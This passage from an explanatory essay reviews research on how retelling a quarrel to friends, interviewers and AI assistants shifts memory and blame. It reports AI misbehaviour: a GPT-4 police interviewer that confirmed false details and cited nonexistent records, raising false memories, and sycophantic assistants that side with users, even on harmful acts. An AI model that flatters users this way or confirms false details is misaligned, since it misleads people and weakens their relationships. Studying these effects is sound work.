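| | Friends involved, first student | Friends involved, fourth student | Neutral, first student | Neutral, fourth student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
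| Excusing the friends (1 to 9) | 5.32 | 6.68 | 5.35 | 5.08 |
| Blaming the other group (1 to 9) | 5.17 | 5.75 | 5.49 | 5.04 |
| Wanting revenge on the other group (1 to 5) | 1.77 | 2.16 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| Words about morality (% of the story) | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Words about misconduct (% of the story) | 1.95 | 2.87 | 2.47 | 1.99 |

The first students to read about their friends read the balanced story, and they excused their friends no more than neutral readers excused the same group. By the fourth student in each chain, the friends had become much easier to excuse. Words such as "unfair" and "should" had risen from about one word in 400 to about one in 150. In the neutral chains, the ratings stayed about the same or moved slightly in the other direction.

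The slant came mainly from protecting the friends. One student conceded that the friends had thrown a party but added that they "kept it relatively small". Coders counted more of these excuses at the end of the partisan chains than at the beginning, and found no significant difference between partisan and neutral chains in how the stories treated the other group's faults. Becky did much the same when she said "I moved them" instead of mentioning the bin bag.

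Lee and colleagues conclude that friends of the people in a dispute escalate it. Their data support this more strongly for excuses than for revenge. The fourth students in the partisan chains mostly disagreed with statements about wanting revenge, and their average score was slightly lower than that of the first students in the neutral chains (2.16 against 2.32). Part of the difference between the two kinds of chain arose because interest in revenge fell along the neutral chains. Blame ratings also ended less than a point from the midpoint of the scale.

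The fourth student, like Gareth, may have judged fairly a story that already left out facts supporting the other side. Lee and colleagues advise people to be sceptical of what they hear about a conflict. They suggest testing whether tellers distort less when they have a reason to be accurate, have to answer for what they say, or are writing for a neutral audience.

No student in the chains had taken part in the dispute, so the experiment can't show how passing a story around affects the memory of the person who first told it. It does suggest one risk to Becky's memory. Suppose Gareth tells a mutual friend, who tells another, and a month later someone says to Becky that her friends were only trying to keep the kitchen clean and Lorna went for them. Becky may take this as independent confirmation, although it began with her own phone call. The story might also contain details that nobody in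 the flat would recognise.

### What validation does for the teller

A friend who refused to take any of this in would not be much use to Becky either. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) describes three experiments with 307 students, who spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time they had been intensely angry. Their stories included roommate troubles, thefts and unfaithful partners. Each student then described the experience to an experimenter, who followed a flexible script and either validated the anger with comments such as "Of course you'd be angry about that" or invalidated it with questions such as "Why would that make you so angry?"

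Positive emotions dipped in both groups while the students were writing. Once the students began talking, these emotions returned to their starting level or rose above it in the validated group, but didn't recover in the invalidated group. In the two experiments that tracked overall mood, validated students returned to their starting mood, while invalidated students generally went on feeling worse. The groups didn't differ significantly in negative emotions, so validation seems to have restored some good feeling without reducing the anger.

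The experiments had no neutral listener, so they can't rule out that a student's mood would have recovered anyway after a few minutes of talking to someone polite. If it would have, the results show that a dismissive reply does harm, not that a validating one helps. Either way, it matters which reply an upset person gets, so a friend who wants to avoid the problems Lemay and colleagues describe shouldn't start by questioning whether Becky has any right to be angry.

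Good listening may also make people more open to the other side, which some psychologists study as intellectual humility. In their review *Listening and attitude change*, DeMarree, Chang and colleagues conclude that high-quality listening makes speakers feel psychologically safe and encourages open-minded reflection, so that they consider perspectives they otherwise wouldn't. Jennifer Cheavens, the senior author of the Ohio State research, argues that people who feel understood can take feedback on how they might change. If so, a supportive call could have made Becky more willing to think about Lorna's double shifts.

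### Acknowledging anger without endorsing the story

The Ohio State experiments seem to contradict Lemay and colleagues, who found that support made people less forgiving. This is probably because they studied different kinds of support. In Lemay and colleagues' model, confidants validate negativity toward a particular adversary, while the Ohio State experimenters validated a feeling without saying who had been right.

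The difference can depend on a few words. Gareth could say "I understand you feel angry" without judging Lorna. "Of course you'd be angry about that", which the Ohio State script also allowed, goes a little further, because it suggests that what happened was enough to make a person angry. "Lorna was out of order" judges Lorna, and "anyone would have snapped" excuses Becky's conduct. Gareth said both of these things to Becky and barely mentioned how she felt.

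There is reasonable evidence that acknowledgement alone helps the speaker. The Ohio State students' mood recovered without anyone telling them that their roommate was to blame. In the study of friends on video calls, speakers tended to recount more facts to listeners who summarised their perspective, showed empathy and acknowledged what they heard (a correlation of 0.60). The correlation for advice, encouragement and factual questions was 0.44, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. Both correlations may partly reflect the length of the call, since longer calls give both people time to say more.

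Lemay and Gelfand recommend that partners first offer empathy and a chance to vent, then help the person see that both sides probably share the blame. An experiment on support through online chat, *When chatting about negative experiences helps* (2020), fits the second part of this advice. People prompted to reinterpret a bad experience fared better than those prompted to go back over its upsetting details. They also more often used "you" to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want", which may have helped them step back from the experience. But the study was about coping, and people can feel better about a quarrel without judging it more fairly.

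None of these studies gave people the same quarrel to talk about and compared a listener who only acknowledged their feelings with one who endorsed their account. Lemay and Gelfand's percentages don't provide this comparison, because their term "empathy" refers to a partner taking the teller's side. Friends who are good at acknowledging feelings are presumably often quick to endorse the teller's account as well.

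The two may also be harder to keep apart in practice, because tellers can assume agreement that nobody has expressed. In Cologne, nearly all the students who heard nothing about their listener's guess assumed it had been right. Becky expects Gareth to be on her side, so she could easily take "that sounds infuriating" as a judgement on Lorna.

She may not remember his exact words for long, either. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues report that people often recall their own part of a conversation better than their partner's. In one study, people recalled 16.7% of what they had said a week earlier and 12.7% of what the other person had said. In another, they recalled 5.6% and 2.6% after three or four days. Some experiments haven't found this advantage, but in all of these studies people had forgotten most of the conversation. If Gareth had added that the bin bag was a bit much, she might have forgotten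 the remark within days and kept only the impression that he had backed her up.

For that reason, a question might work better than a gentle correction. If Gareth had asked what Lorna said before she shut her door, Becky would have had to mention the apology herself, and he could have stayed sympathetic.

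## A chatbot that tells a witness he is right

Gareth wasn't in the flat on Tuesday, so he could only give an opinion. But witnesses assume that the police officer running a lineup knows the right answer. Psychologists call it confirmatory feedback when someone in that position tells a witness that a memory is correct. They have studied it in people since the 1990s. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave the interviewer's job to a chatbot.

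### "Good, you identified the suspect"

In 1998, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield asked witnesses to a filmed crime to pick the culprit from a lineup that didn't include him, so everyone picked an innocent person. The experimenters then told some of them "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. Compared with witnesses who were told nothing, those who were told they had identified the suspect remembered being more certain when they made their choice, getting a better view of the culprit, and paying more attention to him.

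In *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, Wells, Olson and Charman (2003) repeated the experiment with 253 students, who watched a man drop a bomb down an air shaft. The experimenters gave the feedback either immediately or 48 hours later, and varied when they asked about certainty. Students who heard that they were right recalled being 64% to 76% certain on average, depending on the timing, while those who heard nothing recalled being 37% to 44% certain. The standardised effect was 1.19, and neither delay changed it significantly. Those told they were right were also more willing to testify in court that they had picked the right man, averaging 4.9 to 6.3 out of 10, against about 3 for the others.

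Wells and Bradfield's explanation is that people hardly notice at the time how sure they are or how well they can see. When asked later, they work out an answer from the feedback, reasoning that if they picked the right man, they must have had a good view. In a 1999 experiment, the two researchers largely removed the effect by having witnesses think privately for three minutes about their certainty, view and attention before getting any feedback. By the same logic, Gareth would have less influence on how sure Becky remembers being if, before phoning him, she had asked herself how sure she was.

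People are bad at judging whether feedback has influenced them. Of the students told they were right, 65% said this hadn't affected their answer about certainty. Yet among students who denied any influence, those told they were right recalled being about 67% certain, while those told they were wrong recalled being about 41% certain.

In the lineup experiment, confirmation had a large effect and bad news had no significant effect, the reverse of what happened in Cologne. This is probably because the Cologne students already assumed they had succeeded, while the witnesses were unsure of their choice and so learned something from confirmation. The experiments also measured different things: the tone of a recollection in Cologne, and remembered certainty in the lineup experiment.

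The lineup effect has been much better tested than the saying-is-believing effect. *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014), a meta-analysis covering 7,000 participants in North America, Europe and Australia, again found that telling witnesses they were right had large effects. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* studied 134 witnesses to real crimes at an identification suite in the United Kingdom. They answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect. This feedback could not be randomly assigned, because it depended on whom the witness had picked.

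Confirmation most changes a witness's memory of having been a good witness. An earlier meta-analysis, *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006), found large effects on how witnesses remembered their certainty, view and attention, but smaller ones on more objective matters, such as how long the culprit had been in sight. That is closer to a change in confidence than to a change in memory of the evidence. Becky might similarly come to remember knowing all along that the electricity was a dodge, without remembering any of Lorna's words differently.

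### Confirming a guess

A 2001 experiment by Maria Zaragoza and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, shows that confirmation can also affect which events people remember. After people watched a film, interviewers pressed them to answer questions about things that had never happened in it, so they had to invent answers. The interviewers confirmed some of these answers and responded neutrally to others. A week later, people were more likely to remember an invented event as part of the film, and were more confident about it, if the interviewer had confirmed it. One to two months later, they were also more likely to bring up the confirmed events unprompted.

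This experiment isolates the effect of agreement unusually well, because the false detail always came from the witness and the interviewer's confirmation was compared with a neutral reply rather than a contradiction. It also suggests how a sympathetic listener could give someone a false memory without inventing anything. Suppose Gareth had asked which of them raised her voice first, and Becky, who wasn't sure, had said "Lorna, I suppose". If he had answered "Of course she did", Becky might later remember Lorna raising her voice first.

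However, Zaragoza's interviewers insisted on an answer. A friend on the phone usually accepts "I don't remember".

### The robbery video

Chan and colleagues combined misleading questions with confirmation in an early experiment using GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They showed 200 people recruited online a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop. After the participants played a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

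The control group had no interview. A second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false premise. One asked whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Others mentioned a robber's tattoo or a brown hoodie. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved on after each answer without comment.

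The fourth group got the questions from GPT-4, which commented on their answers. When a participant accepted a false detail, GPT-4 confirmed the answer and usually elaborated on it. It told one participant who said yes to the camera question that the answer was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces. It also praised the participant's attention to detail. Participants in both chatbot groups believed they were talking to a police chatbot.

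After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about the video, including "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" For the five critical questions, any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale counted as a false memory. All but six participants returned a week later and answered the same questions again. The percentages in the table are shares of the five possible false memories, not shares of people. Confidence runs from 0 to 3.

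| | False memories at once | False memories after a week | Confidence at once | Confidence after a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The agreeing chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as no interview. But most of that difference can't be due to agreement, because the survey, which included no agreement, also doubled the number of false memories. The scripted chatbot produced slightly more false memories than the survey, but the difference wasn't significant.

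### What agreement added

The two chatbots asked identical questions, so the comparison between them is the one that matters. Immediately after the interview, their false-memory rates differed by 9.6 percentage points (p = 0.04), or about half a false memory per person. This is a standardised effect of roughly 0.4, about a third of the size of the lineup effect. A week later the difference was 8.4 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). The effect probably didn't disappear during the week, since the gap hardly shrank, but about 50 people in each group is too few to be sure.

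Even the 9.6 points aren't the effect of agreement alone, because the agreeing chatbot also repeated the false detail, added new ones that fitted it and praised the witness. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people are more likely to remember a suggestion as something they saw if they have come across it repeatedly, so the repetition might have increased false memories even without agreement.

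The chatbot also disagreed with people. Its instructions were to tell witnesses who rejected a false detail that their answer didn't fit the evidence or what most people had said. One participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. That false memory counts towards the 36.4%, but it came from a chatbot that contradicted the participant and claimed to have better information.

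To measure the effect of agreement alone, an experimenter would need a chatbot that says only "that's right" when a witness accepts a false detail and nothing when a witness rejects it. Another group could hear the detail repeated without being told whether it is right. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

The confidence results have a similar problem. Immediately after the interview, the two chatbot groups didn't differ significantly in confidence. After a week, the group with the agreeing chatbot scored higher (1.12 against 0.79, p = 0.03), which Chan and colleagues treat as a sign of a lasting effect. But every false memory scored at least 1 for confidence, and most of the averages are below 1, so the averages must include zeros for people who had no false memories. The scores therefore depend on both how sure people were and how many of them had any false memories. Confidence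 in true memories was much the same in all four groups.

Unlike in Cologne, trust in the listener didn't seem to matter. Participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy or more empathetic didn't form significantly more false memories. Participants who had used chatbots less formed more false memories, as did those who were more interested in crime investigations and, oddly, those who were more familiar with AI in general.

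### Why the control group caught up

Over the week, the gap in false memories between the agreeing chatbot's group and the control group, which had no interview, narrowed from 25.6 points to 16.4. This was almost entirely because the control group's false memories nearly doubled, while the chatbot group's stayed about the same.

The control group was never interviewed, but the first memory test asked them whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car and whether one had a tattoo. A week later, some of them may have remembered a car and a tattoo from the robbery, forgetting that these details came only from the test. Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error, and Chan and colleagues suggest it as an explanation. Their memory of the video had also faded by then, which would make them more likely to guess "yes". The other groups had already met the false details in the interview, so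 little in the first test was new to them.

Chan and colleagues infer that false memories from a chatbot may be especially stable, because their number didn't increase significantly in either chatbot group. But the average could have stayed steady while some people dropped a false memory and others picked one up. The study also had no control group that took the test only once, after a week, so we can't tell how many false memories the first test created.

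### False details slipped into a chat

Later experiments partly support the idea that conversation makes misinformation more effective, but they don't test the effect of agreement. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read a news article. Some then read an AI-written summary of it, and others discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots included false points. People who talked to a misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most points as having been in the article.

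In a report on the study, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, Hedrih (2026) writes that the misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than the honest versions or no summary, and that the difference could have been chance. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot also remembered fewer of the article's real points and were less confident about those they did remember. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, the chatbot did not change people's confidence in their true memories. The newer experiment had 36 people in each group and tested their memory only immediately afterward.

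A chatbot can pass on false details without being especially clever. Chan and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a social robot gave people wrong words before a memory test. The robot misled them about as much as a human did, and 77% of the wrong words turned up in their memories.

An AI-written document can also distort memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and then, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, particularly if they identified strongly with the police. Asking people to watch for errors, or showing them police body-camera footage, largely prevented this. McGregor and Holmes's students, however, still favoured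 the side they had argued after rereading the whole story. Perhaps people can more easily correct a false detail that came from someone else than a verdict they have argued for.

None of these studies repeats the witness experiment, and the MIT Media Lab, where Chan and colleagues did the work, lists no replication in its overview of the group's research on false memories. The evidence for a difference between the two chatbots therefore still comes from one experiment.

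Telling a chatbot what happened doesn't distort memory by itself. Dando and Adam (2025) showed this with 90 mock witnesses in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*. Ten minutes after the event, a third of the witnesses answered a chatbot's brief questions about it, a third answered a person's, and the rest weren't questioned. In a full interview a week later, those who had talked to the chatbot recalled an average of 56.7 correct details out of 111, compared with 52.5 for those who had talked to a person and 38.2 for those who had talked to nobody. Neither of the questioned groups made significantly more errors than the group that had talked to nobody. The chatbot's questions were plain and not misleading, so an assistant that asked Becky similar questions on Tuesday night might help her remember the quarrel better.

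### From a robbery to a quarrel

A person who watches a stranger rob a shop gains nothing by believing that the robbers came by car, but Becky would look better if Lorna had shouted first on Tuesday. She might therefore accept a false detail that helps her more easily than the witnesses accepted the car, and resist one that makes her look worse. The witness experiments can't show how much this matters, because none of their false details made the witness look better or worse.

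The police chatbot also seemed to have its own evidence, because it claimed to have records and to know what other witnesses had said. When Becky tells an assistant about a quarrel, it has only the account she typed, and she knows that.

In the robbery experiment, the interviewer supplied the false details, whereas a person describing a quarrel supplies most of the details herself. An assistant could still add some when it restates the story. If Becky writes that Lorna came home and they argued, and the assistant replies that it must have been horrible to be shouted at in her own kitchen, it has added the shouting and the kitchen. Becky might notice and correct it. If she doesn't, she is more like the witness who accepted the interviewer's false detail about the car.

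But Becky's account was misleading mainly because of what she left out, and these experiments are about things people wrongly added. An assistant can confirm Becky's claim that Lorna changed the subject to electricity, but it can't confirm that Lorna never apologised unless the question comes up. So although confirmation can strengthen a guess, the witness experiments give little reason to think that being confirmed would make Becky forget an apology she chose not to mention. The participants also didn't judge blame, which is what researchers have mainly measured when people discuss their own conflicts with an assistant.

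## Discussing a real conflict with an affirming assistant

Suppose Becky had typed her story to an AI assistant on Tuesday night instead of phoning Gareth. The experiments closest to that conversation are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). In one of them, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with an assistant that either took their side or criticised them. Those whose assistant took their side thought they had been more in the right than those whose assistant criticised them. A second 2026 study compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one and found no sign that the affirming one made people blame the other person more.

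These results seem to conflict, but the two teams compared the affirming assistant with different things and asked people different questions afterwards.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 language models on three sets of messages. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions or plans about 48 percentage points more often than human advisers, who endorsed them 39% of the time. The second set was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers, who had heard only the poster's side, had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The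 paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be roughly the average of 48, 51 and 47, in percentage points.

For the advice requests and the harmful statements, the rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or criticised the user's conduct. The typical model did one or the other in 885 of its replies to the 3,027 requests for advice. The 48-point gap therefore applies only to replies that took a side, and models tell users who ask for advice that they were right much less often than the figure suggests.

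Companies have since replaced most of the models in that audit. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that small models anyone can download still took the user's side very often. Before the team retrained them to consider everyone involved, these models cleared 75.0% of the posters whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The team also gave them pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. In 62.9% of the pairs, the models told both narrators that they weren't in the wrong. If Becky and Lorna had each typed their own version to such a model, it might well have cleared them both.

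The more recent evidence on leading models is in scores, which can't be compared with these percentages. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave 20 real conflicts to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same models then rated all the replies from 1 to 7 on statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." Most models had low to moderate average scores. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest, all above 4.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest. Replies to personal conflicts scored higher than replies to work conflicts.

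Anthropic's 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance supports the same conclusion. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that, across tens of thousands of real conversations, sycophantic replies were most common in relationship advice. The paper also cites it as evidence that users can push an assistant towards validating them. None of these measurements covers the newest models. Assistants probably agree with users more about quarrels than about most other subjects, but any current percentage would be much less certain.

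### Imagining someone else's conflict

Cheng and colleagues ran two vignette studies, with 804 and 801 participants, who were asked to imagine that they had written one of four Reddit posts. The forum had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. The posts appear in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, the narrator spends Christmas at a brother's house and tells the family that the narrator's wife is six weeks pregnant. The brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, cries for the rest of the day after hearing the news.

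Participants then read a reply that said the narrator either was or was not in the wrong. They wrote a message to the other person in the story, then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair score averaged their ratings of three statements, including "I should apologize for what happened". The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7. It also includes the later study of real conflicts.

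| | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Real conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Perceived rightness | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In their messages, three quarters of the people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an affirming one.

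The first vignette study also varied the tone of the reply. Some people read a warm, chatty reply, like one from a close friend, and others read a neutral, machine-like one. Tone did not significantly affect how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the second study, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when they thought a person had written it, but the label did not detectably change their view of who was in the right.

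This result may differ from that of the Cologne experiments, in which trust in the listener mattered, because the Cologne listener gave no reasons for his opinion. The replies about the pregnancy gave arguments, and someone can find an argument convincing without having a high opinion of its source. The participants also had no stake in the story. A person who has never met the crying sister-in-law can change sides without consequences, which may partly explain why the effects were larger for imagined conflicts than for real ones.

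### Eight turns about a real conflict

Participants in the live study had to recall a conflict of their own that closely resembled one of four examples. In one example, a person leaves a sibling out of a small party and the sibling is hurt. In another, a person goes to an ex's art show without telling their partner. According to the preprint, the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes and screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited.

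In all four examples, the participant is the person who upset somebody else, so the study is mostly about how people judge their own offences. It is better evidence of how Becky would come to see the bin bag than of how she would come to see Lorna's pans. Baumeister and his colleagues found that people give understandable reasons for their own offences and tell the story with a clear ending, so the participants probably arrived with a defence partly prepared.

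Each participant wrote a brief account of the conflict, including their side of the story, and then discussed it for eight turns with one of two assistants, both versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it. The chat opened with a standard offer of help, so participants could adapt what they wrote to the assistant's opinion only from their second message on.

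Afterwards, people who had talked to the affirming assistant rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). With about 400 people in each group, these intervals imply standardised effects of roughly 0.6 and 0.26. The effect on perceived rightness is about as large as the effect of arguing one side of Kim and Jim's quarrel, but the effect on willingness to repair the relationship is much smaller.

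Participants rated how right they were after the chat, and the preprint describes no earlier rating. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the two groups should have started out alike, so the gap between them must come from the conversations, but it doesn't show which group changed. Cheng and colleagues report that the gap was 25% of the average in the group with the disapproving assistant, which puts the two averages at about 4.2 and 5.2. The disapproving assistant caused the whole gap if participants would have rated themselves at 5.2 before the chat, and the affirming assistant caused it if they would have said 4.2. Their starting average could also have been anywhere in between, or both groups could have moved in the same direction.

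The affirming assistant was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. In the preprint's analysis, fewer than one in ten of the assistant's replies raised that perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this kept people's attention on themselves and so made them less willing to make amends.

This is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary criticism and the other person's view separately. An assistant explaining why it was wrong to leave out a sibling will almost always mention the sibling's feelings. The replies must also have affected what people typed next. Someone whose assistant asks how Lorna felt after a double shift has to write about the shift, and so practises recalling it. Someone whose assistant says that anyone would be fed up can keep writing about the pans. Part of the gap in rightness could therefore come from what participants told the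 assistant rather than from its opinion of them.

### Affirming against neutral

To isolate the effect of active affirmation, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared the affirming assistant with one that neither agreed nor disagreed. Language models tend to side with the user even without instructions to, so the team had GPT-4o write a reply with no instructions about whose side to take, then used a second step to remove any validation.

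The paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues is mainly about close relationships. In a three-week trial, users of an affirming assistant became less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral one. One possible explanation was that discussing a conflict with the affirming assistant made people think worse of the person they had fallen out with. The team tested this in a separate preregistered study of 1,099 people and reported that a single conversation with the affirming assistant did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with the neutral one.

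They report this in a footnote that gives no effect sizes, but the sample was large. If the team divided it into two equal groups, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect as small as 0.17. It would almost certainly have detected an effect on blame as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found on perceived rightness, and very probably one as large as their effect on repair, but it could have missed a smaller effect.

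Both results could hold if criticism caused most of the effect in the live study. People usually expect a listener to be on their side, so disagreement may have a larger effect than agreement, as it seemed to in Cologne. The three-week trial showed a hint of the same pattern. Users of the affirming assistant felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not detectably more than users of the neutral one.

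Some evidence supports the opposite view. In the lineup experiment, confirmation had the larger effect, probably because the witnesses had been unsure of their choice. Cheng and colleagues selected ambiguous conflicts, in which many people may have had doubts about their own conduct, and agreement can have the most effect in those cases. In another of Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two assistants. Those who used the affirming one gave it higher ratings for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (a standardised effect of 0.39).

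People may also read neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral assistant in their experiments, and they report that people often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval. If Becky writes that she put the pans in a bin bag and the assistant moves straight to ways of splitting the chores, she may conclude that it saw nothing wrong with what she did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a model to take no stance on harmful acts. The model stopped openly endorsing the acts but still tended to validate the user's feelings and accept the user's framing. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it answered that the user's feelings were valid.

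If people hear neutrality as approval, comparing affirming and neutral assistants will understate the effect of approval. This probably doesn't explain the whole null result, though. The second step in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' procedure was meant to remove language that people might hear as approval, and the 391 people clearly noticed the difference between the assistants. They rated the affirming one much higher for validating them and recognising their strengths (0.73). The same sort of support had no detectable effect on blame among the 1,099.

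### In the right, but not because she was wrong

The two teams also asked about different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own behaviour, while Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked about blame for the other person. One judgement can change without the other. Someone who kept a party small can decide that this was reasonable and still think their sibling had a right to be hurt. Becky could become convinced that anyone would have used a bin bag by then, without thinking any worse of Lorna.

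When students passed a story about their friends' dispute along a chain, they slanted it mainly by making excuses for their friends, which gives this some support. An affirming assistant may work in the same way. Cheng and colleagues gave their assistant instructions only about the user's conduct and did not tell it to criticise the other person.

The null result for perspective-taking is harder to explain this way. If the affirming assistant made people less willing to apologise by leaving the other person out of the conversation, people who used it should also have been worse at taking that person's view. They weren't detectably worse, even though the neutral assistant was meant to present several perspectives. Either the missing perspective matters less than Cheng and colleagues suggest, or it matters only in comparison with an assistant that argues the other person's case.

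Both differences between the studies could well be contributing, but the published results can't separate them because neither team asked about perceived rightness after conversations with a neutral assistant. Criticism would explain the gap if a neutral group had also averaged about 5.2, while affirmation would explain it if that group had averaged 4.2.

The 1.03 points come from comparing an affirming assistant with one told to find the user's conduct morally unacceptable, so they don't measure the effect of talking to an ordinary assistant. The affirming version was the more realistic of the two, because it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did at the time. Hardly anyone would come across the other version. Becky would want to know how an ordinary chat compares with no chat, or with a more even-handed one. The best evidence on the second comparison is the null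 result, which concerns blame.

The choice of comparison also affects findings about trust. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the affirming assistant more than the disapproving one and were more willing to use it again, and concluded that developers have little incentive to make assistants less agreeable. When Yu and Rau showed about 1,000 people replies at five levels of validation, people trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies most, and trusted the assistant less when it sided strongly with the user or flattered them. People seem to dislike being told off more than they like being flattered. Developers therefore have more room to make assistants less agreeable than a comparison between praise and condemnation would suggest, although Yu and Rau's participants were rating replies to conflicts that weren't their own.

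### When the assistant seems objective

In the second vignette study, the affirming reply raised perceived rightness and lowered willingness to repair more strongly among people who thought the adviser was objective. Becky knows that Gareth is her friend and can discount what he says, but she may not think of an assistant as having a side. In the preprint, 7% of the people who had discussed their conflict with the affirming assistant described it, unprompted, as objective or unbiased. The figure for the disapproving assistant was 8%, which was not significantly different.

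An assistant that knows only Becky's version is no more independent than Gareth was. Batista and Griffiths (2026) found in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that information chosen to suit a person's hypothesis makes them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

However, the researchers measured perceived objectivity with a rating and didn't assign it at random. People may call an adviser objective because they already find the advice convincing. A better test is to change how objective the assistant seems and see whether its influence changes too. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,610 people, who all discussed a real conflict with the same affirming assistant. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the assistant might "agree with and validate you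 even when you are wrong". Others saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being, a banner with only a notice that the chatbot was AI, or no banner.

Both warnings made the assistant seem slightly less objective (a standardised effect of −0.11) and less trustworthy. Neither significantly changed people's answers when asked, after the chat, whether their behaviour had been "in the right or in the wrong". The estimates were −0.08 and −0.09, with confidence intervals that reached −0.19 and −0.20. A small but useful benefit remains possible, because those intervals include effects larger than 0.15, the smallest size the team had decided in advance was worth caring about. The warnings changed perceived objectivity so little that the experiment is a weak test of whether it matters.

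Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that people can see through an affirming assistant and still be swayed by it. That may be true, and would fit the finding that the AI label made no difference in the vignettes. But their experiment had no neutral or disapproving assistant, so it can't show how much the affirming one swayed people. If affirmation adds little to what people already think of themselves, a warning would have little influence to remove, and the result would look the same.

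### What nobody asked the participants

None of these experiments measured memory for the conflict, and no other 2026 study of people discussing their own conflicts with an assistant appears to have done so. Cheng and colleagues measured perceived rightness and intentions, and the 1,099-person study measured blame and perspective-taking. A person's rating on the rightness scale can rise from 4.2 to 5.2 without any change in their memory of the argument.

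The timing makes it even harder to infer a change in memory. Participants in the live study answered the questions right after the chat, when they had just spent eight turns going over the details. McGregor and Holmes found a slant in their students' memories only at six weeks. If an affirming assistant affects memory in the same way, we would not expect to see the effect within an hour.

The researchers also had no record of the original conflicts, so they couldn't have checked anyone's memory against the facts. They did have the short account that each participant wrote before the chat. A second account a few weeks later would have shown whether participants with the affirming assistant had dropped more of the details that counted against them, but the study ended on the day of the chat.

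## How long the effects of talking to an assistant last

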